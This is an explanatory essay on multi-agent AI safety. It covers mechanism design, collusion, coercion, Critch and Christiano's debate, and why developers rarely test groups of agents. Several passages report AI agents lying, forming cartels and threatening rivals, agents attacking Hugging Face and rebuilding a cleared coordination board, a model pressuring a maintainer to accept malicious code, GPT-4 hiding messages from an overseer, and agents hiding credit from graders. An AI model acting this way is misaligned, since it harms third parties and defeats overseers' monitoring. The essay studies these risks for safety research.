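| Task | Who proposes it | What researchers have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get truthful reports | Dafoe and colleagues; Hammond and colleagues | Payment rules with people, and a small auction with language models | Reliable rules for complex advice written in prose |
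| Reward agents for helping one another | Hammond and colleagues | Learned rewards and contracts among simple reinforcement learners | Learned payments between strong language-model agents owned by different companies |
| Keep learning agents stable | Hammond and colleagues | Penalties in public-goods games with people and simulated learners | Rules for large, changing populations of advanced agents |
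| Prevent price collusion | Hammond and colleagues | Changes to learning or market rules in narrow economic settings | A general method that also covers language models |
| Use AI to design institutions | Dafoe and colleagues | Learned auctions, and a redistribution rule that won votes from people | Institutions for mixed populations of people and AI agents |
| Build trust through reputation | Dafoe and colleagues; Hammond and colleagues | Rating systems in human marketplaces | Lasting identities and reputations for AI agents |
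| Fund shared safety tools | Hammond and colleagues | No payment rule for this purpose | Government support for tools that companies undersupply |

A method that works in one row can fail in the next. Second-price auctions give bidders no incentive to misstate their values, yet Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which automated bidders kept adjusting to one another and failed to settle on bidding their true values. A marketplace operator would therefore need to test how the bidders learn as well as check the auction's proof.

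The evidence on price collusion needs similar care. One proposal for reducing collusion is to change the tick size, the smallest step by which a seller can change a price. Hammond and colleagues cite the same 2022 study to support larger steps in one place and smaller steps in another. Regulators shouldn't treat this proposal as ready to use until someone resolves the discrepancy.

Dafoe and colleagues also see a drawback in letting AI design the rules. Machine learning can find approximately truthful auctions in cases too complicated to solve with a formula. But the result may be hard to explain or prove correct, and people may trust a voting system partly because they can understand it. A company might accept an opaque rule for assigning delivery routes to its own robots. Rival companies would have more reason to ask how a rule works before using it to divide money among themselves.

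Funding the work in the last row of the table is itself a public-goods problem. Companies have a reason to pay for communication protocols because they make their own agents more useful. They have less reason to pay for incident-reporting systems, since much of the benefit goes to rivals and the public. As with the test suite, the cost of a shared incident database hardly depends on the number of users, so voluntary funding is more likely to succeed. Companies would still have to be willing to report their own failures.

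### When cooperation harms outsiders

Skills that help agents cooperate can also help them work against others, an objection that Dafoe and colleagues raise to their own agenda. Sellers who coordinate can overcharge buyers, and criminals can use reputation systems to find reliable partners. AI agents could also cooperate against humans, as Critch and Krueger feared.

The same skills can also support coercion. An agent that understands another's needs can offer it a better deal or find its vulnerabilities. An agent that can make binding promises can also make more believable threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a hacker who locks a victim's files and demands a ransom. If the hacker can guarantee to restore the files after payment, the victim is more likely to pay, which makes the extortion more profitable.

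Cooperation often depends on some coercion, so removing every coercive element wouldn't solve the problem. A contract, for example, is useful partly because breaking it brings a penalty. Competition can also teach agents to cooperate, as when members of a team learn to work together to beat another team. Such training could increase both teamwork and hostility.

Dafoe and colleagues reply by hypothesizing that large improvements in cooperative skill usually benefit society if they are widely shared. By definition, cooperation helps those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that may be smaller. The earlier public project shows both the appeal and the weakness of this reply. Its net values to the three agents were −10, +2 and +3, and the two supporters could push it through only by lying together. If all three agents can make binding deals, the opponent can pay the supporters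 6 in total to drop the project, which leaves all three better off than if it went ahead.

With the skill shared, the group no longer loses 5 from the project. But the opponent is still 6 worse off than when nobody could collude, and the supporters have gained 6 by threatening to build something harmful. So wider cooperation can produce a higher total than collusion and still leave a victim worse off than before either skill existed. The skill may also not be widely shared. Hammond and colleagues warn that people with more agents, or more powerful ones, could use them to exploit people with weaker agents.

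A second reply is that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everybody makes them, just as two chess players who both train hard may have the same chance of winning as before. Dafoe and colleagues say this argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth around. They think deterrence can restrain destructive coercion, and cite the caution of leaders with nuclear weapons. Dead Hand shows the limit of the argument. Even if both sides have automatic threats, a false alarm in either system could start a war that neither side wanted.

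Dafoe and colleagues also argue from history that large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small rivalrous ones. Single cells joined to form larger organisms, and tribes grew into cities and states. This history is weak evidence about who benefits, because a successful structure need not be good for each of its parts. Dafoe and colleagues note that multicellular life depends on restraining individual cells. People would need some assurance about their place in a larger system of AI agents.

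A more practical reply is to choose research that helps cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring contracts that require everyone's consent over threats that one agent can make alone. They also favour cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Hammond and colleagues also propose reputation systems and limits on the commitments that agents may make, and want people to keep control of decisions such as launching nuclear weapons.

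These choices reduce some risks but do little to prevent collusion. All the members of a price-fixing cartel may consent to it, but their customers have no say. A listener can ignore cheap talk, but that doesn't protect a third party whom the talkers are plotting against. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing each message might destroy the hidden part, but watermarks, which hide a signal in text in a similar way, have proved surprisingly resistant to paraphrasing.

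There is a stronger case that research aimed directly at collusion improves safety more than general capability. Hammond and colleagues call for tests of whether AI systems can collude against the methods meant to oversee them, and for ways to detect and prevent it. Even this work could teach a malicious developer which signals to avoid, but it gives overseers tools that ordinary progress in AI may not provide. Communication among agents with the same goal, by contrast, will probably improve anyway because companies can sell the improvements.

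Training agents to bargain well is the hardest case to judge. Stronger general reasoning won't by itself remove an agent's incentive to hide what it knows, so research on bargaining could prevent conflicts that would otherwise persist. It could also produce agents that are better at excluding or threatening people. An experimenter could measure part of this risk by adding a third party who is harmed by a deal but has no say in it. If training raised the negotiators' gains by increasing the third party's losses, a higher cooperation score would be a warning sign.

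## Why multi-agent instruction receives little safety attention

By 2020, researchers had published long lists of the safety problems that groups of AI systems could cause. Six years later, Anderson found that developers still rarely tested for them. Work on multi-agent systems is common, because companies want teams of agents to write software and do research for them. But most of that work measures how much a team gets done, while safety researchers study whether the team also does things that its principal or an outsider would object to.

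### How large the gap is

The clearest evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about the tests they ran on a new model. On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that these cards contained hardly any multi-agent evaluations. The only examples were some basic tests of what agents could do together, in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Cards published since may include more. Anderson works for an organisation that promotes research on cooperative AI, so he has a reason to look for a gap, but anyone can check his claim against the published cards.

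In the Vending Bench Arena simulation, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed that training, together with some training specific to business tasks. When it left both out of the training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Testing Claude alone would not have revealed the threats or cartels, because it would have had no rivals.

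The evidence that research papers neglect multi-agent instruction is mostly expert judgement. In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that much of the technical research on catastrophic AI risk had focused on one person and one system. Later that year, in a post comparing research areas, Critch found little work on robustness at the scale of institutions or societies. He noted that one paper on the subject, by Tom Dietterich, had only eight citations.

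The number of multi-agent safety papers has clearly grown since then, but their share of all safety research is harder to determine, and Anderson gives no count. Any count would depend on how one classifies borderline work. For example, Stojanovska and colleagues measured wrong answers to delegated questions. This could count as performance research, or as safety research, because a handoff that loses the type of a book could also lose a restriction. Studies that teach agents to cooperate are just as ambiguous, because the same skill can help them collude.

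Developers' stated priorities may also help explain the neglect. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* has main headings for topics such as evaluating alignment, overseeing very capable systems and resisting attacks, but none for multi-agent safety. It does discuss the risk that a model will collude with the model monitoring it. Most of the works it cites date from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of priorities after the incidents of 2026.

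Funding is the hardest of these to compare. Anderson gives no total, and a total for research grants would leave out developers' spending on their own experiments, such as Anthropic's 120 runs per model of agents in conflict over a codebase. It would also leave out product spending that affects safety. For example, training a model to work under an orchestrator may change how readily it follows its peers. The case that multi-agent instruction is neglected is therefore strongest for system cards and weakest for funding.

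### Starting with one system

One reason for the focus on single systems, which Critch and Krueger themselves suggest, is that they are simpler, yet getting one to do what even one person wants remains difficult in many domains. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch compares delegation between one person and one system to a building material, since someone choosing between clay and wood for a house should know how clay behaves.

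This is a good reason to start with single systems, but only if there will be time to study groups afterwards. Critch expects very little time, because companies can't sell a powerful system that won't do what customers want, so a method that solves this problem also leads companies to deploy the system.

Critch and Krueger state this expectation as the multiplicity thesis. Soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more people to share control of it, for institutions to reproduce its abilities, or both. Outsiders will want a say because the system can have a large impact. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never planned for success. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own.

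Developers were running large numbers of agents before anyone had solved alignment for one, which is sooner than the thesis requires. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, and the main model involved was unreleased, so the attack did not depend on a sale or a competing laboratory.

This weakens the argument for leaving groups until later, but research on single systems is still useful. Many of those agents were already looking for ways around their tasks when they found the message board, and better individual training might have stopped them. Shen and colleagues' agent teams also behaved much better on most tasks when they ran on Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.1.

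### What companies will do anyway

Researchers might also leave multi-agent problems alone because companies have strong incentives to solve them. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that aligning one system with one customer won't be neglected, because it is so profitable. He counts Netflix's competition for better film recommendations as an early alignment problem. He expected companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to run fleets of interacting machines, and similarly predicted that it would not be neglected at all by 2030.

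He seems to have been right about the effort. According to Anderson, public information shows that developers now train models to work as sub-agents, and they have strong incentives to train them in larger and more complicated groups. But this training can create safety problems. OpenAI thinks it contributed to the agents deferring to one another in the Hugging Face attack. Limits on words or turns also encourage agents to exchange short messages that people may find hard to interpret.

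Rewarding individual contributions can cause a different problem. Anderson expects agents that can see one another's work to hide their contributions so that others can't claim the credit. Suppose one agent finds the cause of a bug and another writes the fix. If a grader divides the reward according to who seems to have contributed most, the first agent may do better by hiding the cause until it can write the fix itself.

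A difference reward would give each agent the full 10, since neither half of the work was worth anything without the other. The first agent would then gain nothing by hiding what it knew. But difference rewards are hard to calculate for work like this, and adding a second model to look for false claims of credit may not solve the problem. Anderson argues that as long as such claims earn a reward, agents will be under pressure to make them more subtly, or to collude to hide them from the second model.

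A company also has less reason to solve problems that arise between its agents and another company's. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute the example of self-driving cars from Uber and Waymo that have to coordinate with each other. A national regulator could impose common rules on both companies, but no regulator can impose them worldwide.

Safety researchers might leave teamwork among AI agents to companies because companies have commercial incentives to improve it. Those incentives are a poor reason to leave the safety of that teamwork to companies too, because training for teamwork appears to have contributed to the largest known failure.

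### Who pays for safe interaction

Safe interaction between different companies' agents is a public good because it benefits all the companies and the public. Critch expects disasters to come mainly from externalities, which are harms to people other than those who cause them. In his example for the Future of Life Institute, Alice drives to work because it helps her arrive on time, but the pollution affects everybody.

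Suppose a set of tests for interactions between agents costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five developers. The tests are worth 20 in total, but no developer will pay 10 for a benefit of 4. Now suppose one developer runs most of the agents, so the tests are worth 12 to it and 2 to each of the others. The total is still 20, but the large developer will build the tests and the others will free-ride. An industry with one or two dominant companies may therefore provide more of this public good than an industry with many small ones.

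Developers have provided some of this public good. Anthropic published its experiments on groups of agents, and OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also had a private reason to prevent such attacks, because its agents broke into parts of its own research systems. These examples don't refute the explanation, because economic theory predicts that developers will provide too little of a public good, rather than none.

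A more serious difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to research on single systems, since rivals can read a published paper on alignment as easily as one on collusion. The explanation works only when combined with Critch's claim about profit. A developer can charge customers for making its model more obedient, even if rivals later copy the method. It is much harder to charge them for making the model less likely to join someone else's agents in harming a third party.

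### The cost of testing groups

Testing groups of models can be expensive because there are so many possible groups. Ten models need ten individual tests, but they can form 55 pairs and 715 groups of four if a group may include copies of the same model. Each group test also requires running several agents, often for longer than a single agent would need.

But a developer doesn't have to test every combination. Stojanovska and colleagues found large losses of accuracy when an orchestrator delegated to copies of itself, and Anthropic produced a conflict over a codebase with only three agents. Cost can't explain why system cards leave out tests this small.

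It better explains the lack of tests on very large groups. A test with three agents might not have revealed what the far larger group in the Hugging Face attack would do. Anderson argues that tests of single agents, even if they produce the same bad behaviour, can't show how a swarm will develop or what it will be able to do. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. A short test that ended when the board disappeared would have missed its return.

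### Problems without an owner

Sometimes nobody has the job of preventing a failure. Critch told the Future of Life Institute about arranging a medical appointment during the COVID-19 pandemic. One person books the appointment, another tells the doctor, and a third asks the insurer to approve the cost. If one step fails, the patient gets a large bill. Everybody involved wanted the patient to get care, and nobody is clearly to blame. Critch expects the most dangerous AI failures to look like this.

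Critch and Krueger describe a similar possibility with two developers. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks one important ability. Group B publishes an algorithm, which Group A's system finds and uses to gain that ability. The system may now be too powerful to stop, but neither group alone created the danger. Even if people in both groups could foresee the result, each group might still have good commercial reasons to carry on.

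The law may make the neglect worse. Critch argues that under most legal systems, a harm is easier to define and punish when one party is responsible for it. Companies would then work hardest to prevent harms for which a court could blame them, and least to prevent harms that several companies cause together.

A lack of ownership can't explain every case of weak safeguards. OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 and had set up the tests, so responsibility for the group clearly lay with OpenAI, although ownership inside a company can also be unclear. The explanation is more convincing for agents from different companies, and developers have little experience with such groups so far.

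### Leaving coordination for later

Some people accept that groups of AI systems will need rules but expect future institutions to write them. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic and a pessimistic view of this expectation. On the optimistic view, people who have powerful, well-aligned systems will agree on how to use them safely without any special technical work. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have also reached agreement without a formal hierarchy.

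The pessimistic view is that institutions won't keep up. In the First World War, armies had machine guns and mustard gas but still used older tactics, and casualties were unprecedented. Critch and Krueger also imagine half of humanity suddenly thinking a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. At that speed, the 14 years that led to the Montreal Protocol would pass in about five days.

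Critch and Krueger leave open which view is right. They say pessimism is most useful when it prevents its own predictions from coming true, and conclude that researchers should study the problems in technical detail before society urgently needs solutions. This is a value judgement about how to prepare, and an optimist could accept it and still give the work a low priority.

The disagreement became more specific later in 2020, when Critch argued that progress on alignment was inadequate for what he calls existential safety, the prevention of AI risks as serious as human extinction. He said this concern was about half his motivation for writing the post that compared research areas. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, challenged him in the comments.

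### Critch's ratings

Critch scored ten research areas out of 10 and called the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows how much he thought each area helped with existential safety and how neglected it was, including his forecast for 2030. He also named the simplest setting in which each area applies, again with the number of humans first.

| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
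|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | Zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | Single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
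| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 for helpfulness, partly because he feared that fleets of machines would learn to cooperate without humans, so involving several agents was not enough to earn a high score. The three areas that involve several people average 7, compared with 4.75 for the four areas with one person. Interpretability, which aims to make a model's reasoning understandable to people, got 8 although it needs only one person and one system. Mechanism design falls under computational social choice, the use of algorithms to model and make group decisions.

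No area in the table has single/multi as its simplest setting. Critch listed only topics that already had groups of researchers, so the omission suggests that he saw no established field for instructing several systems on behalf of one person. Some research may still have addressed the problem, because work on a simpler setting can also apply to several systems. His neglect scores don't measure the size of a field. He called human-robot interaction fairly established but scored it as more neglected than its size suggested, because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it.

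### Christiano's reply

Critch argues against relying on alignment partly because he thinks progress on it brings powerful systems into use sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. He made the same argument about robustness research, and Christiano questioned that argument's assumption about how companies decide when to release a system.

If companies wait for a fixed level of reliability before releasing a system, better research only makes the release happen sooner. But they might instead release once a combination of qualities, such as reliability and speed, is good enough. Suppose a system now scores 4 on each, and both scores rise by 1 a year. The table shows what happens if research immediately adds 2 to reliability.

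| When the company releases the system | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 6 | In two years, with reliability 6 | Now, with reliability 6 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 12 | In two years, with reliability 6 | In one year, with reliability 7 |

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he treats it as roughly the only factor. Opus 4.5 behaved better in teams than Opus 4.1 on most tasks, which is some evidence for Christiano's version. If companies released models at a fixed level of safety, successive models would be about equally safe. But one pair of models isn't enough to settle the question, and a release can become both safer and earlier.

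Christiano also thought that Critch had left out the most direct benefit of alignment. Very capable AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, and developers who can control what their systems try to do can reduce that risk.

Christiano saw obvious ways to handle larger groups once one AI system could be aligned with one person. A company or government could use the same methods to align a system with the whole organisation. AI systems that represent individuals could also deal with one another through markets and democracies. He asked Critch which remaining risks technical research could reduce. He supported improving institutions directly, but didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

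Critch answered that giving every person a more powerful agent doesn't automatically make society healthier. He wanted systems that serve their users and also fit into society, behaving in ways that outsiders can see are fair and beneficial. Otherwise people will fight over what the systems are doing and whom they favour.

They also disagreed about a story Critch wrote, in which automated companies trade with one another ever faster and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Christiano asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to its board, or work hard to secure food and oxygen. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to act without checking in, because rival boards had done the same. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but none could risk slowing down alone.

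In that story, each automated executive can be faithful to its board and still take part in a social dilemma. It is unclear whether aligned agents would also help their boards escape it, for instance by negotiating a binding contract like those in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments. Christiano thought protecting human values would put a company at very little disadvantage. Critch agreed about the long run but thought companies that ignored those values could win the early competition.

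Another participant suggested that people could ask their aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. Critch had already opposed leaving questions about group decisions to future AI systems, because people who haven't studied those questions won't be able to check the answers.

The truces in Anthropic's codebase experiment give some support to both sides. Capable agents can sometimes resolve a conflict without a mechanism designed for it. But some of these agents left their own users worse off by doing so, so an agent that can bargain won't necessarily do it on its user's behalf.

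The Hugging Face attack is less informative about this argument, because Critch and Christiano were discussing agents that faithfully serve different people, whereas OpenAI's agents served one company, and did so badly. Someone who expects aligned agents to coordinate well could reasonably say that these agents weren't aligned.

### Copies that fail together

The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to treat groups of agents as a distant problem. In addition to OpenAI's case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test. Anderson notes that copies of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers this case less serious than OpenAI's, but it shows that agents from more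 than one developer have coordinated when they were supposed to work independently.

These cases also show a weakness in judging a group by how often one of its members fails. Critch calculates that, to be 55 per cent sure that a million operations will all be safe, each must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994 per cent, assuming that failures are independent. If a million copies always succeed or fail together, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being safe, there is a 55 per cent chance that all of them are safe and a 45 per cent chance that all of them fail at once.

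Shared failures could start with a message that spreads between agents, or with something in an environment many agents share, such as a company's main code repository. Anderson argues that a model could contribute to such a failure without having a hidden goal that it pursues everywhere. It could behave well in most situations but badly in one that thousands of its copies encounter on the same day. A developer that calls its models safe because they lack a consistent harmful goal would overlook this risk. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 acknowledges that a model may be misaligned only in certain contexts, but Anderson thinks it underestimates the danger of many copies failing together.

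He recommends that developers monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Developers usually do use a different model, but one from the same family. A developer that makes only one family of models would have to let another organisation's model read what its agents are doing.
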